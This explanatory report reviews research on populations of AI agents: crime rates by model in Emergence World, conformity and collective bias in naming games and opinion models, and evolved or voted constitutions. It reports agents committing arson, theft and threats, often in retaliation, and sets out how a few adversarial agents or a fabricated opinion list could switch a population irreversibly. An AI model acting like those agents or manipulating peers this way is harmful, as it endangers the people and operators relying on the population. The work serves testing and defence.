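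The evidence about Claude is thin. All three violations came from one agent, the risk researcher Kade, on day 10. By then the Gemini agent Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This may have been retaliation, since Kade targeted only Flora. If Kade had adopted the norms of a violent world, it might also have robbed agents that had done nothing to it. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so we don't know how Kade would have responded there.

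Chance could also explain some of the difference. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world and 1,826 in the Claude world. At its mixed-world rate, it would be expected to commit about 1.3 violations in the Claude world, and there would be about a one-in-four chance of it committing none. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the whole claim about Claude still depends on one quarrel.

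The second Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. On day 12 it published a statistical study of aggression in its world, with four predictions to be scored later, and it built a brick monument to the agents that had died. Emergence AI goes well beyond what happened when it writes that "Claude-based agents", in the plural, adopted coercive tactics, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

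The change in the Grok agents is much larger. They committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, when their rate in the Grok world would have produced about 105. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of that size, but there are other candidates besides norms:

- The roles were different. The three Grok agents in the mixed world were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and the intelligence specialist. The figure for the Grok world covers all ten roles, including the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. It would be fairer to compare the same three characters in both worlds.
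- A Grok agent in the mixed world had fewer neighbours who hit back. Since much of the violence in the Grok world was retaliation, calmer neighbours would reduce it even if the agents' attitude to rules stayed exactly the same.
- The Grok world lasted about four days and the mixed world ran for the full 15, so the two rates cover different stages of a world's life.

Akkil and colleagues also describe the surrounding norms inconsistently. They attribute the Grok agents' restraint to a "low-violation majority", but they say the Claude agents in the same world were exposed to a "high-violation majority". Most of the agents broke few rules or none. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, a rate of 0.6% against Flora's 7.8%. When two agents running on the same model in the same world differ this much,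 the fall in Gemini's average from 5.3% to 4.2% means very little.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) provides better evidence for the restraining effect. In it, agents from six model families decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Agents running Qwen never cooperated on their own, but when one Qwen agent joined four cooperative models under an elected manager, it cooperated every time and gave about 19 tokens on average. Even without a manager, cooperation reached 99.5% over 20 rounds when four Claude agents played with one Qwen agent, although peers alone were not enough in every mixture. The agents saw only anonymous labels for one another, so the Qwen agent must have been responding to what the others did.

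Outside such games, agents may know more about their peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that peers' identity affects how much a model gives in to a majority, and that most of this effect disappears when the model reasons step by step. In Emergence World, each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, but the list of residents didn't name the other agents' models. The same mixture may therefore produce a different result if agents can see one another's vendor.

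Knowing why an agent changes would also help. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses psychology's distinction between informational influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence about the right answer, and normative influence, in which they go along to avoid conflict or win acceptance. Kade's thefts fit neither description well, because they escalated a conflict with the agent whose behaviour Kade had supposedly absorbed, but the Qwen agents fit better. An experiment could separate drift from retaliation by adding one arsonist to a world of Claude agents and recording whether its victims ever harm anyone other than the arsonist.

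Normative drift therefore seems likely to restrain a badly behaved agent, at least when it is the only one joining a well-behaved majority. We don't yet know whether bad neighbours corrupt a well-behaved agent in this setting, which is the more important question for most operators.

### Conflicting crime counts

Another weakness of the mixed world's rates is that nobody outside the company can say how many crimes there were. Emergence AI gives 352, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the classifier's unaudited output for the same world comes to 600. The last figure is higher partly because it includes deception, failed attempts and diary entries in which agents mention a past crime. The gap between 352 and 237 has no such explanation, since both are supposed to count punches, thefts and arsons. The smaller figure even includes Kade's threat, which is none of these. The paper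 also gives Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

The violation rates by model use the smaller figure. In the extreme and unlikely case that all 115 missing crimes belonged to the Grok agents, their rate would be about 5.5%, higher than in the Grok world, and the main evidence for drift would disappear.

The press mostly repeated the company's figures, with some mistakes. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* both give 352 crimes for the mixed world. Gizmodo misreported 98% of votes in favour as 98% of proposals passed. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, credits only the Claude world with keeping its entire population, but the Gemini world did too. Readers of the blog post should bear in mind Gizmodo's point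 that Emergence AI sells the kind of safety architecture it recommends based on these results.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, and the company and the paper also explain the levelling off differently. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI says crime levelled off when seven of the agents died, which is a simpler explanation. The deaths also weaken the company's own suggestion that mixing models may "partially mitigate runaway escalation", because a world with only three living agents has fewer potential criminals and victims.

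### Testing a mixture before relying on it

These results are a poor basis for choosing a vendor. The researchers ran each configuration several times and found the same general pattern, but their figures come from one representative run per world, and they do not claim to rank the models. They chose cheap versions to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks, and the Grok version had reasoning switched off. All four companies have since released newer models. Ten agents is also a small population, and the experiment did not vary the number.

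The method is more useful than the ranking. A realistic test uses the same models in the same proportions as the real population, with the same tools and the same information about one another's identities. If outsiders will bring their own agents, the test should include some of those too. Dey, who heads Emergence AI in India, told Shaastra that the agents within a single company may be built by different organisations, and that some may have been tested less than others. It makes sense to run the test several times and swap the models between roles, so that conflict caused by a role isn't blamed on the model. Another run should include one hostile agent to show how the population responds to provocation.

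The test needs at least three kinds of measure. The first should track whether the agents keep working and stay solvent, which would have exposed the problem in the GPT-5-mini world. The second should count serious violations as a share of actions, so that short and long runs are comparable. The third should check what agents say against records they can't alter. At the clinic, that would mean checking the booking system when an agent claims that its patient has no appointment.

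The first week deserves the closest attention. After three days, the classifier had flagged 244 actions in the Grok world, 90 in the Gemini world, 30 in the mixed world, 12 in the GPT-5-mini world and none in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the final outcomes were essentially fixed within a week and that early prediction looks feasible. But they drew this conclusion in hindsight and did not try to predict the outcome of a new run. With only five worlds, some early difference will always seem to predict the outcome.

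A first-week review would also have given the Claude world a perfect record for honesty, because the classifier flagged nothing there until day 10. The mixed world's worst day was day 11, with 162 new flags, more than in the whole first week. A quiet start is therefore weaker evidence that a population is safe than a violent start is that it is unsafe. An operator can stop a test early if the population goes wrong immediately, but should let a promising test run for as long as the intended deployment, or at least well past the first week.

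Emergence AI is less optimistic than the paper about catching trouble in time. It says agent societies reach tipping points where coordination collapses suddenly, and warns that an operator who monitors and then intervenes may be too late. Five worlds are too few to establish that as a general rule, but the Grok world lasted only about four days. For actions that nobody can undo, a runtime gate is safer. This is a check in the software that blocks an action unless its conditions are met. In Emergence World, the only condition for setting fire to a building was that the agent had to be near it.

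## Predicting whether a population will keep its position as it grows

Operators usually test a small population and then run a larger one. If ten booking agents at the clinic settle into releasing the slots they don't need, the operator can't tell from that test alone whether 500 would do the same, because a group's size can change which position it adopts and how firmly it holds that position. Researchers can partly predict these effects in two simple settings, one where agents meet in pairs and remember their last few meetings, and one where every agent sees what all the others support.

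### The naming game

In the naming game mentioned earlier, randomly paired agents each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each then learns what its partner chose, and the program picks another pair. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, so a shared word has to emerge from many separate pairings.

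Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 agents choosing among ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but described a two-player game and didn't mention a wider population. Populations running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama still each settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents.

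Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good choices. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with choosing at random. Yet all 40 populations of such agents settled on M. This is collective bias, a group preference that arises from interaction when the members individually have no preference or the opposite one. The effect was weaker with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. M won 26 of 40 runs, which could be due to chance.

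The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third meeting. After a match, an agent repeats its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switches 97.3% of the time. These habits are the same for both letters, so second choices are still balanced. But after two mismatches, playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent picks M 85% of the time. If the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would pick Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picks it only 45% of the time. Across the most common histories, M's share of third choices rises to 56%. As agents choose M more often, they match on it more often, and they rarely switch after a match.

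An operator who asks an agent for its preference before it has met other agents will therefore miss the bias, which appears only in how the model responds to particular histories. Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version of Llama 3.1 without that training showed a collective bias as early as the second meeting.

### Overturning an established word

The researchers then tested how firmly a population keeps to one letter. They filled every agent's memory with that letter and replaced some agents with ones that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of these fixed agents that switched the whole population.

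| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The 2% figure is the most alarming but has the weakest evidence, because it comes from three runs in which agents remembered only three meetings, while the other models had ten runs and a memory of five. The highest figure, 67%, is no longer a minority. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%, but applying that number to agents would be unsafe because their threshold varies so much with the model and the word.

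In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that any of this is spontaneous. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. The models may just be reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the game's code makes agreement trivial by favouring whichever word last matched.

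In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked said it was playing one opponent. If agents had always kept the first word that matched, different pairs would have settled on different words and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few agents that never change their word can overturn a consensus, or why Llama 3.1 abandons Q without being prompted to.

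The reply is convincing about collective bias, since knowing the theory of coordination games doesn't explain why a model would favour M. The critics have a stronger case against using these populations as stand-ins for people. An operator who only wants to predict the agents has less reason to care where their behaviour came from.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues, from the same research team, showed a group reversing its members' preference in their work on "straight" and "gay". They wanted to vary the population size from two agents to many thousands, but calling a model for every choice would have cost too much. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so the researchers gave the model each state, recorded the probability it assigned to each word, and stored the results in a lookup table. A simulated agent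 finds its current memory in the table and picks a word using the stored probabilities.

To check the shortcut, Flint and colleagues compared stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 for each of 64 memory states. Four states differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about three. Whole populations of live agents also closely matched the simulated ones in the three cases tested. The method depends on the agents having two possible answers and a short memory, so it wouldn't work for agents with open-ended tools and conversations. These checks also don't address whether results from such simplified simulations carry over to real use.

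In groups of 24 agents, tested across 11 word pairs and four models, interaction could amplify a preference that agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse the one they had. The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which agents have a fixed bias, produces only amplification. An operator relying on that theory would therefore expect a group to exaggerate its members' preferences but never to reverse them.

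The effect of size is clearest for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African", between which a single agent was neutral.

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can put either word into most agents' memories before the model's bias has much effect. In a large group, this luck averages out, and the small bias in each meeting pushes steadily toward one word. Above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Alibaba's Qwen with "Black" and "White". Mixed results across tests with 24 agents are therefore no evidence that a population of 10,000 could also settle on either word.

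Growth can also prevent agreement. Small Llama 3.1 populations always settled on either "old" or "young", but above a certain size some runs never settled. The same happened with "less" and "more". Apart from these cases, the pattern of growing certainty also appeared when agents could add short justifications for their choices, although the researchers haven't yet checked whether reversals occur there too.

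All these populations began with empty memories, but the mathematical analysis by Flint and colleagues suggests that a large population that has already settled can behave differently. For GPT-4o, consensus on either word was stable for all 11 pairs. A large group starting with empty memories would choose the favoured word every time, but a group already using the other word would keep it. A population's position therefore depends on its history as well as its size and model.

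### Conformity against bias

An agent in the naming game sees only what its recent partners did, whereas an agent on a message board or in an open vote can see the whole group's position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied the second situation in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "open borders" and "closed borders" to "cats" and "dogs".

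Most of the populations had 50 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 with the opinion each supported. The agent answered with the opinion it wanted to support, which became its new position. It remembered nothing from earlier steps, and the list didn't include its own current opinion.

To find the group's position, m, subtract B's supporters from A's and divide by the total number of agents, N. The result is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 for an even split and −1 when everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m, and for almost all models and opinions the results fitted one curve:

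P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so P(m) rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 an agent ignores the others and picks at random, and the larger β is, the smaller the majority needed to make its choice nearly certain. The number h is the model's bias, which is positive if the model leans towards A. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so with a bias of 0.1, B must lead by ten percentage points to cancel the model's preference for A.

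Suppose the clinic's 50 agents can either release spare slots at once (A) or hold them until evening (B), with β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. But if 48 of the 50 already hold their slots, an agent chooses A only about 4% of the time. About two of the 50 will then support A at any moment, as before, because the bias towards releasing slots is too weak to move the group away from B.

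The equation for this curve also describes a magnet made of many small magnetic units. Each unit tends to align with the others, while an outside field pulls them all in one direction. If the tendency to align is strong enough, the magnet can stay pointed against the field. Similarly, a population can hold a collective position that opposes its members' own bias. This state is metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time. Chance would eventually move a finite population out of it, but the expected wait grows very quickly with the number of agents.

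### When a majority can get stuck

The curve also shows which combinations of conformity and bias allow this. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then 2P(m) − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stays where it is when the average new choice equals its present position:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal line y = m. For β = 2 and h = 0.1 there are three, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The group tends to return to either of the outer two after a small disturbance. The middle one is a tipping point, where 30 of 50 agents support B. A group with fewer than 30 B supporters tends to move towards A, and one with more tends to get stuck on B.

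A larger bias towards A raises the curve on the negative side, and the two lower crossings move closer together. At the boundary they merge, and the curve just touches the diagonal. Two conditions hold at that point:

1. The curve and the diagonal have the same slope. The slope of the curve is β(1 − m²) wherever it meets the diagonal, and the slope of the diagonal is 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β).
2. They also have the same height. Solving m = tanh[β(m + h)] for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

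Putting the first result into the second gives the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck on the opposite side:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh√(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441 ≈ 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is below this boundary, so a majority can stay stuck near m = −0.93. A bias of 0.4 is above it, and even if all 50 agents started out holding their slots, about 8% of the next choices would be to release them. Each release makes the next more likely, and the shift continues until nearly every agent has switched to A.

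The boundary rises with conformity, from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so stronger conformity allows a population to remain opposed to stronger preferences. At β = 1 or below, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once, so no group can get stuck this way.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. One of Gemma's pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Starting from an even split, its populations always moved to the first. When 35 of 50 agents started on the second, some runs ended on the first and others on the second. With 45 of 50, practically every run ended on the second. For "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", populations ended on the opinion Gemma prefers from every starting point.

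The researchers also tested the boundary directly. For each model, they used 20 opinion pairs and started ten populations per pair with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model disfavours. Groups below the boundary mostly kept that opinion, while those above it returned to the favoured one. This is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers had fitted the curve to single choices and used it to predict what whole populations would do.

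### Why a group stays switched

Some agents can push a population to the disfavoured side. De Marzo and colleagues added agents with a fixed opinion and later removed them. If there are z fixed agents per ordinary agent, and all of them support B, the position an ordinary agent sees changes from m to (m − z)/(1 + z). As z grows, the side favouring A becomes harder to sustain, and at the tipping point the population can no longer settle there.

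In the clinic example, the tipping point is at z ≈ 0.28, so 15 agents that always hold their slots would eventually switch the other 50. If the operator then removed all 15, the other 50 would stay near m = −0.93, which is stable even without outside pressure because each agent sees a list of ordinary agents holding their slots and follows them. The effect of the 15 persists even though none of the remaining agents remembers them. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

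By the same calculation, six agents that always release their slots would be enough to return the group to A, because the model leans towards A, and the group would stay there after they left. With a bias of 0.4, enough intruders could still hold the group on B while they were present, but it would return to A once they left.

In the experiments with the gender pair, the researchers added 35 fixed agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the population switched opinion and did not switch back after the fixed agents left. With "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect. Across models and opinions, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

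De Marzo and colleagues write that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population irreversibly, but in their main demonstration, the 35 adversarial agents made up 41% of the combined group. That was more than necessary, since the same population also switched during a gradual test that never used more than 30. The researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases, but the main demonstration looks more like a takeover by a very large faction than subtle manipulation.

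The intruders' visibility may matter more than their number. Ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few intruders that post constantly, or that a ranking algorithm promotes, can have the effect of a much larger group. An attacker could also show the ordinary agents a fabricated list of opinions without adding any intruders. At the clinic, checking who is on the list would therefore protect the population better than counting messages.

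### Does conformity weaken in larger groups?

All of this assumes that β and h stay roughly the same as the population grows. De Marzo and colleagues checked three models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, with lists of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents and three opinion pairs. The curve kept its shape, and conformity stayed level or rose slightly with size, while bias tended to fall.

Both trends make it easier for a group to get stuck. If the clinic's agents had a bias of 0.3 in a group of 20 and 0.2 in a group of 500, with β at 2 in both groups, the small group would always recover, but the large one might not. An operator who tested only the small group would wrongly conclude that the starting mix doesn't matter.

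Older models showed the opposite trend. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used the same kind of list with neutral opinions, so the curve needed no bias term. β fell as groups grew, until the agents could no longer reach agreement in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

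*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) suggests that the limit comes from reading long lists. GPT-4o always followed a 75% majority, however long the list was, but it followed a narrow majority less reliably as the list grew. This decline disappeared when Itkin added a count of each side to the prompt. The reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the count.

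GPT-4o may still be able to count, but not do so when asked which opinion to support. When Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, it stayed accurate on long lists, and De Marzo and colleagues had also found little difference in simple counting tasks. Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents rather than 80, but doesn't treat the absolute numbers as reliable. Conformity seems to depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the group, so an operator should measure it at the intended population size.

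### What the model leaves out

The experimental prompt gives an agent little information besides the list. It contains no arguments, no consequences and no record of what the agent just supported. Following the majority is a natural response to that, and agents that know their own position may be less likely to change it. The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that had it. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings they tested, but β and h shifted enough that some opinion pairs might cross the boundary with a different wording.

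Real agents also rarely interact with the whole population. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks where each could debate only its neighbours. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, and each had a position on a seven-point scale. They varied how strongly agents were linked to others with the same initial opinion.

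With Llama 3.2, opinions moved towards agreement that it was the same ship when links between the camps were common. When agents were linked only to their own camp, several positions survived, which a model with two options can't represent. Populations running Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on any network. Their opinions shifted only when the researchers also told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours.

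That information didn't always help the majority. In one set of Llama runs, only ten of the 100 agents initially agreed with the statement. Once agents could see their neighbours' opinions, agreement became the most common position in every network with links between the camps, probably helped by the model's tendency to accept positive statements. The details may not generalise, because the runs used small models, one topic and a single network for each level of separation, but they show that an operator can't assume that more information about peers will protect the existing majority.

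Itkin's analysis helps identify when the simple curve is safe to use. If every agent reacts to the same group-wide figure, treating the population as copies of one average agent becomes more accurate as the group grows, with the error shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. If separate communities see different information, part of the error remains however many agents there are. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on the pattern of links and may even grow.

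De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it takes the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even start. By this definition, a population that prefers tea but gets stuck on coffee is misaligned, although nobody is harmed. Flint and colleagues likewise say that their notion of misalignment doesn't correspond directly to a conflict with human values. A model's bias can be undesirable, in which case people may want a majority that holds out against it. Before using any of these measurements, the operator has to decide which position is acceptable to the people affected.

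Those people may include the members of a mixed group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents made many small adjustments that changed the conventions people settled on, without trying to persuade anyone. To an outsider, the result may look like an agreement people reached by themselves.

### Measuring a population before it grows

An operator can estimate β and h without running a population, using one agent and a set of made-up lists. The agent has the same model, harness and prompt that the real population will use.

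1. Write down the two positions that matter, such as releasing slots and holding them. Prepare lists of the intended size with different splits, from everyone on A to everyone on B.
2. Show each list to the agent many times, shuffling the order and the names, and record how often it chooses A. Eleven splits with 50 repeats each take 550 short calls. Splits near the point where the agent is undecided are the most informative.
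3. Fit the curve. Since ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2β(m + h), ordinary logistic regression is enough. The slope of the line is 2β, and the line crosses zero at m = −h.
4. Calculate h_c and compare it with the size of h. If β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c, the population can get stuck on the side the model disfavours.
5. Run a few live populations with 95% of agents starting on that side. If they recover when the theory predicts they won't, or the reverse, something that the curve leaves out is affecting the outcome.

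If agents remember their past interactions, the operator should also test them with different histories, including pairs that are identical except that the two options are swapped. If the agents' answers don't swap too, the population may develop a collective bias even if an agent with an empty memory shows none.

If the bias favors the acceptable position and exceeds h_c by a wide margin, the population should return there after most disturbances. A bias close to the boundary is less reassuring, because a larger group or a small change of wording could move the population across it. If the bias favors the wrong position, the operator can change the instructions or the model and measure again. Otherwise, the population will depend on its starting mix or on continued pressure to stay where people want it.

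The easiest precaution for a population that can get stuck is to control its starting mix. The clinic could begin with most agents releasing their slots and add newcomers in small batches, so that the share of releasing agents is well above the tipping point when each batch joins. If it added 450 untested agents to 50 well-behaved ones, the newcomers would determine the outcome. If the population has already switched, temporarily adding agents with fixed behavior can bring it back, but the operator should find out what caused the switch before removing the fixed agents.

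The operator can also change what agents see of one another. Each agent could choose before learning what the rest chose, or see the reasons for each position without the number of supporters. Both changes should lower β, although none of these experiments tested them. Dividing the population into groups that rarely see one another may stop a bad position from spreading, but it can also keep a good position from reaching a group stuck on a bad one. After any such change, the operator needs to measure the curve again, because the change may affect an agent's bias as well as its tendency to conform.

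## Writing the rules: human-written, evolved and voted constitutions

Besides controlling the starting mix, an operator can give every agent the same written rules, called a constitution. A person can write these rules, a search program can improve them by trial and error in a simulation, or the agents can propose rules and vote on them. Researchers have compared the three approaches only in small populations, mostly of five or six agents.

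### Voting on taxes in Project Sid

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera ran an early experiment with voted rules. They put agents running mainly on GPT-4o into the video game Minecraft, where the agents could gather materials, make tools and talk. The experiment on rules had 29 agents, while the largest simulation they analysed had 500.

An agent in Minecraft has to move, talk and plan at the same time. If separate model calls control its speech and its actions, the two can contradict each other. In an example from *Project Sid*, one agent asks another for a pickaxe. The second answers "Sure thing!" but goes exploring instead, and the first tries to mine with a tool it never received. Altera's design, PIANO, runs about ten modules in parallel, including memory, goals, social awareness, speech and physical skills, and they all read and write one shared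 record. A module called the Cognitive Controller reads a filtered part of that record, makes the main decisions and sends them to the other modules, which keeps speech and action consistent.

In the tax experiment, 25 agents paid taxes and voted, three influencers campaigned either for or against taxation, and one agent managed the election. The researchers' constitution set the tax at 20%. Every two minutes, agents had 20 seconds to put that share of their belongings into a community chest. Five minutes into a 20-minute run, voters and influencers commented on the constitution. The election manager turned the comments into amendments, the agents voted, and the new version took effect at the ten-minute mark.

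Before the vote, agents paid about 20% in tax whichever side the influencers were on. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax influencers pushed payments up. With the constitution frozen, payments stayed level despite the campaigning, so the influencers seem to have changed payments by changing the law, not by persuading agents to break it. Agents without the social and goal modules paid more after the vote in both conditions.

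The agents obeyed without any police, which is encouraging, but each configuration had only four runs and the agents lost little by paying. The vote is less reassuring because three of the 28 agents in effect wrote the law. These anti-tax influencers had prompts that gave 5–10% as the right rate, and the population adopted that rate. An operator who lets agents vote should check where the wording of each amendment came from.

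### How a constitution evolves

The agents in Project Sid could only amend a law that people had written for them. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) had a search program write the constitutions instead. They tested each constitution on six agents on a 6×6 grid, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Three agents had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 of gems for a market. Each agent saw only the squares around it. On each of 40 turns, an agent could move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something away, steal, attack or rest. An attack killed its target a quarter of the time.

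Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer removed the agent that had deposited the least. This gave agents a reason to harm one another, since an agent could survive by depositing more or by making a rival deposit less.

The search began with a deliberately hostile constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It then ran for 30 rounds:

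1. The program kept three separate collections of constitutions, called islands, with up to ten constitutions in each. On each island it picked one to improve, usually a high scorer and occasionally a random one.
2. GPT-OSS-120B received that constitution with its results and wrote a new version. The prompt asked whether the rules were specific enough, whether their order was right and whether agents were wasting turns.
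3. Six agents played the whole game twice under the new version, and the program averaged the two scores.
4. The program kept the new version if it beat an existing one of similar length and score, or if there was none like it yet.
5. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each island's constitutions moved to the next island, so that a good idea could spread without all three islands becoming alike from the start.

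The search took about 180 simulations and cost $50–100. The best score rose in jumps, from 0.104 after one round to 0.254 after 11 and 0.517 after 18, and in round 23 a rule about depositing first brought it to 0.577. Three searches with a single island reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, the last of which got stuck on rules that made agents talk constantly. A second search with three islands reached 0.530, slightly below the best single-island search, so these five searches are weak evidence that using several islands helps.

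### The Stability Score

Kumar and colleagues rated each constitution with a Stability Score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average progress of the two building projects. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The researchers ran the winning constitution and three others ten times each.

| Constitution | P | V | C | S |
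|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| **"Helpful, harmless, honest"** | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| **Written by Claude 4.5 Opus** | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| **Evolved** | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

For the evolved constitution, the three terms are 0.456 + 0.100 − 0 = 0.556. It has seven rules, and when two apply at once, the agent follows the one higher on the list:

1. If you carry anything your team needs, deposit it at once.
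2. Keep your own deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you carry nothing and stand on something your team needs, gather it.
4. Otherwise, move towards the resource your team lacks most, and avoid a square that a teammate is heading for.
5. Give surplus resources to a nearby teammate.
6. Announce a location only if it holds two or more units that your team needs.
7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent attacks you in the same turn.

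These rules specify what to do on a given turn, whereas "Be helpful" left that open to interpretation, and agents interpreted it differently from run to run. One agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information, so it spent its turn announcing the wood instead of depositing it. Under the evolved rules, messages and gifts fell from 62% of actions to less than 1%. Well-intentioned rules could also produce bad results. A constitution called "Altruistic Helper" scored only 0.22 because agents handed resources to one another instead of depositing them.

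The comparison with human-written rules is weaker than it looks. The "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution consists of three general principles that nobody wrote for this game. A person who had watched a few runs might well have thought of "deposit first". Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective when it wrote its rules, but their published prompt describes the game without the score and says there is no explicit winner. The evolving rules were revised using feedback on that score from about 180 simulations.

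The published figures also don't match the published description of the game. One agent is removed every ten turns, so the agents have at most 10 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3) = 180 turns between them. They gather one unit per turn and need 300, so productivity could not exceed 60% even if they spent no turns moving or depositing. The program must have differed from its description. The evolved rules probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

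### Whose idea of stability?

The weights in the score are value judgements, and someone who cared more about violence could rank the constitutions differently. One attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, the same as a four-point drop in productivity, so a constitution that caused one more attack per run but raised productivity by five points would score higher. Claude's rules beat "helpful, harmless, honest" by 21 points on productivity but led to 9% conflict. The order of the two would reverse if conflict had more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity.

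Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights, and the evolved rules always came first, "helpful, harmless, honest" second and the hostile rules last. The evolved rules were bound to beat the three principles with any positive weights, because they had higher productivity and equal survival and conflict. The researchers left Claude's constitution, whose rank could depend on the weights, out of this test.

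The survival term is also less meaningful than it seems. The Overseer removes four of the six agents however well they behave, so V cannot exceed 2/6 and S cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60. Every constitution except the hostile one got the same 0.100 for survival, so the differences between their scores came almost entirely from productivity. The researchers justify the term as protection for the worst-off agent, but that is the agent the Overseer removes on turn ten, which no constitution could prevent. They count a run as successful only if both projects are complete and each team has a survivor. The evolved constitution's scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.570, too low for any of the ten runs to have finished both projects.

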